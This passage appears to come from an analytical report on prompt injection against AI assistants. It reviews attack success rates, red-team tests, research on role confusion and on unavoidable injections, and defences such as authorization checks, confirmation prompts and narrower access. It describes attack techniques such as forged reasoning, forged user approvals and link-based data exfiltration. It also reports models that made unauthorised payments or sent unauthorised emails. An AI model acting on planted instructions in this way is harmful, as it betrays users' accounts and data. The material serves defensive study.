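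How often an assistant obeys planted instructions also depends on the type of task. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment but yielded to more than one in six first attempts when it operated a graphical interface. In the public competition, models were generally most vulnerable when using tools, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had its highest attack success rate, 16.2%, on graphical interfaces. A rate measured on coding tasks is therefore of little use for judging how well an assistant would resist attacks while shopping.

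Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that had worked on their own models in the competition, so that they could make the models more robust. A developer that trained on those attacks could then do well on a benchmark built from the same competition without being equally resistant to new attacks. An attacker that adapts to each model provides a harder test, although the results also depend on the attacker's skill.

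### What repeated attempts add up to

A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, regardless of the results of the others. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. After 300 attempts, it is about 95%.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would give about 38% within ten, which is close to the reported figure, but about 99% within 100, which is far above it.

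The main reason is probably that scenarios differ in difficulty. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate is 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts would succeed in only about 43% of scenarios. The Opus 4.6 results fit this pattern. If attempts with a 17.8% success rate were independent, 25 of them would almost always be enough, yet in about a fifth of the scenarios all 200 attempts failed.

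Reusing a planted text raises an attacker's chance of success less than writing a new one, because the same text often gets the same result against a given model. In the competition, attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model succeeded against it again at least half the time. If a thousand people ask the same assistant to read the same hostile comment, it will probably be hijacked either very few times or hundreds of times, rather than at the low, steady rate that independent attempts would produce.

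An attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed more often than the formula suggests. Zenity's researchers revised their website until ChatGPT Atlas acted on it. In the competition, successes against most models accumulated steadily, but against a few they rose sharply, possibly because participants had found a reusable method. Vendors may respond by blocking an account that keeps sending similar messages or by retraining the model before the hundredth attempt.

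The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If assistants read planted text a million times and obeyed it 0.2% of the time, the expected number of hijackings would be 2,000. It is hard to know whether 0.2% is the right rate for the text that people really plant, most of which is cruder than the attacks in these tests.

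### How close the tests come to registering, resetting and paying

Some of the competition's scenarios involved account actions. In one published example, the user asked the assistant to buy a single pack of coffee, and an attacker had planted text on the product page to make it buy three, but the assistant bought only one. Another attack got the assistant to post a one-star review instead of the user's five-star review. None of the published examples involves an assistant registering on a website or resetting a password.

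Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to the user's task. Buying three packs instead of one is a small deviation when the user has asked for coffee. An assistant might be more likely to notice a much larger deviation, such as registering on an unknown site when the user has asked for a summary of boot reviews. The competition's rates are therefore a better guide to altered purchases than to unwanted registrations.

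The Gray Swan attacks in Astra's system card include unauthorised payments, but OpenAI combines them with data theft and other harms in a single figure. It reports payments separately only in a different test, which placed models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Without instructions about when to ask the user, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 38.0% of the time and Astra 6.8%. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%.

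These tests mostly measured carelessness, since OpenAI does not describe an attacker who planted text. A written confirmation policy reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions about as much as replacing Sol with Astra did. The policy helped Astra less, and one payment error in about 23 difficult cases would still be a lot for a bank.

In another OpenAI test, which is more like Moltbook, the assistant had a browsing task and could reach a simulated message board where posts urged it to reveal private information or approve improper access. Sol followed such instructions 52% of the time. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of cases but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

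The largest gap in these tests is password resets. The tests mostly give the assistant an honest user and hide the attack in something it reads, whereas the people who took over Instagram accounts were the users. OpenAI also tests direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and Astra resisted 99.99% of them. But the Instagram attackers only asked a password reset tool to reset a password, so a model with a perfect score on OpenAI's test could still have sent them the reset link.

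A realistic test would need both real account owners and impostors making the same request in the same words. It would also need account checks such as a confirmation email, a second login step or a bank's fraud controls. Those checks would stop some attacks that count as successes in the current tests, but a test with Meta's faulty code behind the assistant would have shown an attack getting through.

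## Whether the fault lies in the model or in its permissions

If Meta's explanation is right, fixing ordinary software would have stopped the Instagram takeovers. In Brave's test of Comet, the account would have stayed safe if the model had ignored the Reddit comment. Researchers disagree about which kind of fix matters more. Some want developers to filter what models read and train them to tell instructions from other text. Others want the software that executes tool calls to block any action unless someone entitled to it has requested it. Two researchers argued in May 2026 that neither kind of fix can be complete.

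### The evidence against the model

Developers tag text in a model's context as, for example, the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these tags affect the model's internal activity. They put identical passages of web text inside different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

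The researchers then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, it rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's. The model was identifying its own reasoning by style rather than by the tags. In other models, text that sounded like a user's request registered mostly as the user's even when it had a tool's tag, as it would in an indirect injection.

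Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data, the success rate also rose with this confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Adding forged reasoning to a planted command raised the success rate from 0–2% in most models to 56–70%. In another test, rewriting the forgery in a different style without changing its argument cut its success rate from 61% to 10%. OpenAI released all six of the attacked models in 2025, so newer ones may do better. Imitating a model's reasoning was also the most successful type of attack in Gray Swan's competition, though by a small margin.

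These results are strong evidence of a fault in the model, but weaker evidence that training will fix it. A model can resist an injection by detecting where the text came from or by recognising a familiar attack. Ye and colleagues think that current defences rely mainly on recognising familiar attacks, which fails when an attacker writes a new kind of attack.

The best evidence that training and filtering work comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming assistant, and in auto mode a classifier reviews each tool call in place of the user. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test it in 72 scenarios, ten times each, with planted text meant to cause irreversible harm such as financial fraud or the theft of login details. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Without added safeguards, an average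 of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which would be two attempts in 2,160 if the figure covers the same three. The models themselves therefore resisted nearly all the attacks, leaving few for the classifier to stop. This kind of review matters more for a weaker model. OpenAI's comparable reviewer cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well the newer models would resist an attacker who had studied them. The sample of 72 scenarios is also small. Even with no successful attacks, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could be open to attack.

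Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem. He doubts that any version of auto mode would stop an assistant from installing a harmful software package if the instruction looked like an ordinary setup step. He has also argued that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) makes the objection more formally, stating that training or prompting a model to ignore instructions in data "gives no guarantee for a worst-case model".

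### The evidence against the permissions

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review of 89 sources, treats prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization. The assistant acts as a "confused deputy", using someone else's rights for the attacker. On this view, the severity of an attack depends on how much the assistant is allowed to do at that moment, and hardly at all on how clever the text is. Even a perfect filter would only detect a stranger's instruction, without determining whether the requested action is permitted.

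In the review's example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. Before the assistant starts, the software records that this task allows the assistant to read only that week's calendar. It labels the invitation's text as untrusted. When the model proposes to look up the salary, the software refuses because the task does not include access to the personnel system. It also refuses to send the email because the task does not include sending anything. The user can then see what the software blocked and why, and can overrule it once if the request was genuine.

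Neither refusal depends on recognising the invitation as hostile, so an attacker couldn't get around them by rewording it. But this is a worked example on paper, and it doesn't show how often such a system would block things users want.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, give a further reason to doubt filters. One of them examined all 45 injection tasks in two standard tests, AgentDojo and WASP, and for each task came up with an honest user who might want the same action. For example, a user with a new landlord might want to change the recipient of a recurring payment, which would be an attack if a stranger's document prompted it. Some scenarios are a stretch, such as forwarding a security code to a trusted partner, but most are ordinary. A filter that checks only the action or the text can't tell an attack from a legitimate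 request, however well its developers train it.

The authorization view is weakest at the step where a request such as "summarise this week's meetings" is turned into a list of permissions. This is easy for a calendar summary but hard for "deal with my inbox". The review points out that if a language model draws up the list, it is writing the rules meant to govern it, and an attacker who can manipulate the model may be able to widen its permissions. The review suggests ready-made permissions for common tasks, or a draft that the user can edit, but describes the general problem as unsolved.

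### The argument that assistants may always fall for injections

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) reject the idea that prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in data. Abdelnabi was one of the researchers who introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023. The paper's argument has five steps.

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context. The researchers take this from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. Paying a travel refund is right if the head of department approved it and wrong otherwise.

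2. An assistant learns much of the context from text that outsiders can write, and it can verify only part of it.

3. An attacker can therefore invent a claim that would justify the action if it were true.

4. In some cases the true claim and the invented one look identical to the assistant when it has to decide.

5. An assistant that receives the same information in two situations must act with the same probability in both. If that probability is p, it carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to 1.

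If an assistant has no information that distinguishes fraudulent refund requests from honest ones and pays 30% of them, it will pay 30% of the fraudulent requests and refuse 70% of the honest ones. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or higher. Better training can change the share of requests the assistant pays, but it can't reduce both error rates at once.

To test the idea, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that contained none of the usual signs of an injection, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. The sender either falsely claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply or said only that an automatic reply would be fine.

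Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection filter, had to tell the emails apart. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the filters had only the email to go on, and nothing in it could show whether the user had really given permission. The test confirms that text alone doesn't settle that question, but it doesn't show that a system with access to the user's instructions would fail.

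The researchers also gave the emails to two assistants whose users had asked only for a summary. One ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 and the other on SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections. Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it. SecAlign replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The training against injections had made the assistant worse at respecting the user's limits. But the false claim added only three or four percentage points, so the main failure was that both assistants replied without permission whether or not anyone had tried to deceive them.

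A stronger attack used a language model to rewrite the emails after each failure. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. It usually did this by forging an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. The successful emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro 92.6% of the time. Arguments based only on the user's interests, such as the harm a delay might cause, rarely worked on Claude. They worked on GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of cases, although the attacking model sometimes broke its rules by making up an agreement.

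### Whether the conclusion follows

The fifth step is sound, and its proof takes only a few lines. The argument depends on the fourth step, that there are cases the assistant cannot tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge in an appendix that they have not proved that such cases arise in every deployment, and that a trusted means of verification would remove them. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that an attacker "can always construct a context" in which a forbidden action seems legitimate. The theorem doesn't support "always", though the "may" in the paper's title is accurate.

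For account actions, the relevant facts are often easy to verify. The most successful attack in the study relied on a forged message from the user, and mail software could check the user's sent folder for that message. Meta already had the account owner's address. Checking such records gives the system different information when a request is honest than when it is dishonest, so the theorem no longer applies. It still applies to claims that no record can confirm, such as an approval given in person.

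The theorem also allows only two choices, to act or to refuse, while a real assistant can ask the user. The researchers count consulting the user as a form of verification, but in the tests with rewritten emails they told the assistant to send messages directly and not to ask whether it should. The 96.7% therefore measures how an assistant behaves when it has to decide alone.

The theorem also doesn't account for how much harm each of the two errors does. Delaying an honest transfer for an hour does much less harm than emptying an account, so a bank can reasonably choose a very low p for unverified requests and accept the complaints.

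The proof would apply equally to a human secretary with a forged letter, or to an authorization check that relied on the same unverified claim, because nothing in it is specific to language models. It therefore supports giving whichever component makes the decision a way to check whether the claim is true, but it doesn't favour blaming the permissions over blaming the model.

The paper does not seem to have drawn a direct reply, but two months later Siu and colleagues took a position that would answer much of it. They hold that an assistant should never accept a command from a source that the company running it has not authorised. An email is not an authorised source, whatever its sender claims about permission, so the forged message would fail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to rules of this kind because an assistant that disregards every claim in an email will also disregard genuine approvals.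 Both points are right, and an organisation with an approvals system can reconcile them by having the assistant check that system whenever an email claims approval.

### Authorization checks outside the model

A check in ordinary software is the most direct remedy, but it works well only if the software has enough information. Suppose the calendar assistant tries to send the salary details. A check placed beside the model has access to the recipient and perhaps the task, but a second agent could bypass it by calling the email tool through another route. A check at the email service can't be bypassed that way, but the service receives only a valid login and an outside address, so it must either refuse every outside email or let this one through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends several layers of checks.

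Existing products supply some of these layers. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a platform for building assistants, checks every call against the permissions of the agent's role. It has no record of what the user asked for, so an injected call gets through if the role allows it.

The checks slow the assistant down. A firewall can apply a fixed rule in microseconds, but by the review's estimate, judging a call against a task and its history may take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, the checks would add ten seconds to a job with 100 tool calls. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules, and rules that are too strict block things users want.

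### Confirmation by the user

Asking the user for permission is popular with vendors because it needs no new theory of permissions, but people get used to saying yes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence that users approve too readily. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do programming work and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

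Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have added almost nothing, because they refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, which would have brought the total to 943.

The study probably understates how careful people are with their own accounts. The testers worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own code or money at risk, and people may check an unfamiliar payment from their own bank account more closely. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. In October 2026 it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, although its published tests cover only Claude Code. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

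How the request is presented also matters. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. *Authorization Architectures* recommends a prompt that shows the action, the recipient, the data involved and the text that influenced the request, but only for actions with serious consequences. The prompt should also come from ordinary software, because if the assistant decides whether to ask, an attacker can tell it that the user has already agreed, as Zenity did with ChatGPT Atlas.

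### Narrower and expiring access

Limits on access reduce the damage without preventing the deception. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of an assistant that may book one flight to Tokyo, next Tuesday, for no more than $1,500. An attacker who hijacked it could waste some of that money but not buy anything else. Willison similarly advises programmers to let assistants see only the credentials of test accounts with strict spending limits.

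A limit is reliable only if software enforces it. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email combined an authorised internal task with an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the instructions stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending it, but GPT-5.2 still did so in 12% of cases. Clear instructions are worth writing, but they can't guarantee that a model won't send the message, as withholding the email tool would.

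Access can also expire. An assistant's login typically lasts for a period of time rather than for the length of a task, so it may still work after the user has cancelled the job. Shorter periods help against delayed attacks, such as a file of instructions that changes a week after the owner installed it. They do nothing against Brave's attack on Comet, which needed only a few minutes, and they make users log in more often. A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting assistants to tools, includes a compromise in which an assistant starts with few permissions and requests more when an action needs them.

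An assistant with narrow permissions can still do harm by combining them. It may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, and together these can let it steal the file's contents. The September review found no existing mechanism that limits what an assistant may do with everything it has gathered over a whole task.

### The lethal trifecta and separating reading from acting

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can use an assistant with all three to steal private data. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

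The easiest permission to remove is usually the one that lets the assistant send data out. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, using fixed rules that planted text cannot override. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, says the mode isn't meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful. Willison welcomes the setting but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined data thief.

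It is hard to identify every way that data can leak from an assistant. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, which seems safe, but images in those emails could pass data to an outsider when the user opened them. Claude's chat assistant could open only web addresses that the user had typed or that a search or an earlier page had supplied. The researcher Ayush Paul got around this limit with a site that had so many links that Claude could spell out the user's name by which ones it followed. Anthropic closed that gap by no longer letting Claude follow links from pages it had fetched. This was a definite fix, like those for other software flaws, but it removed a useful ability.

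The trifecta describes data theft, and blocking the ways data can leave does little to prevent account actions that send nothing back to the attacker. For those actions, a milder version of the privilege-dropping rule that David C passes on would require an assistant to get fresh approval before changing anything once it has read a stranger's text.

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, applies the idea more finely. It derives a plan from the user's request alone, and a separate program carries the plan out. Text from web pages and emails can fill in details but can't add steps. The assistant could look up a restaurant's opening hours and book a table if the user asked for both. But if an email truthfully said that the manager had approved a refund, the assistant couldn't act on it unless the user's request had provided for that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to this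 loss. The design is also of little use to someone who wants an assistant to read their inbox and do whatever needs doing.

Logged-out browsing is a cruder way to separate reading from acting. The assistant uses a browser with none of the user's logins, so an attacker who hijacks it can't read the user's mail or order from their Amazon account through that browser. The hijacked assistant can still register new accounts, which requires no login, and it could still reach the user's email if it had a connector. The main drawback is that people often want an assistant because it can use their accounts. But users would lose very little if logged-out browsing were the default for summaries and research.

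### Which remedies would have stopped which attacks

The table shows whether each remedy, if properly set up, would have stopped the attack as published. "Unclear" means that there isn't enough public information to tell. The two Atlas attacks have separate rows because OpenAI's safeguards failed in different ways.

| Case | Better-trained model | Authorization check | User confirmation | Narrower or expiring access | Reading separated from acting | Logged-out browsing |
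|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers | Probably not | Yes, on Meta's account; unclear for the video | Only if sent to the owner's existing address | Probably, if resets could go only to that address | No | Does not apply |
| Grok and Bankrbot | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but nobody at xAI could have approved any payment | Mostly, if the $500 daily limit applied | Yes | Does not apply |
| ClawSwarm skills | Unclear | Probably, with a list of permitted servers | Probably for Cron Helper; unclear for the rest | Later instructions only | Later instructions only | No |
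| Comet and the login code | Yes, for that comment | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas and WhatsApp | Yes, for that text | Yes | Yes, if software asked | Yes | Yes, but it would also hinder the newsletter sign-up | Yes |
| Atlas and Amazon | Yes, for that text | Probably, if Amazon made the check | Probably | Yes | Yes, at the same cost | Yes |
| Commands to Claude's extension | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | Mostly |

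Authorization checks have the best record, but that column combines very different checks. Meta needed to compare two email addresses, and Anthropic needed to compare a sender's web address with the right one. Such checks are easy to write and don't require anyone to define what the user wanted. Stopping the attacks on Comet and Atlas in the same way would require software to determine which actions a request like "summarise this page" or "sign me up for the newsletter" permits. This is simple for the summary, which requires no other website. Signing up for a newsletter already involves visiting a stranger's site and typing in an email address, so the software would need a more exact definition of the task.

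A better model would have helped most in the three attacks that relied on comments planted in web pages, all of which were demonstrations. There is no good evidence that it would have helped in the two cases with confirmed losses, on Instagram and from Grok's wallet. The Instagram attackers made the kind of request the tool was built to handle, and Grok may only have translated a message. Training is still useful because it is the only remedy in the table that protects an assistant whose user has given it broad access and turned off the permission prompts. Many users do this. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

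Confirmation would work less well in practice than it appears to in the table, because users don't always read what they approve. Logged-out browsing would have stopped all three attacks on AI browsers and most of what Koi did through Claude's extension, but the extension is designed to work in logged-in sessions.

Several entries could change with more information. The entries for Instagram depend on whether Meta's letter or the Telegram video describes the attack correctly, and those for Grok depend on a deleted post. For ClawSwarm, nobody has published what the assistants' owners had agreed to, or whether the software prompted them before it registered. Koi's account of the extension flaw doesn't specify which approval settings were on. The entries for Comet and Atlas are more certain because the researchers who carried out those attacks recorded each step.
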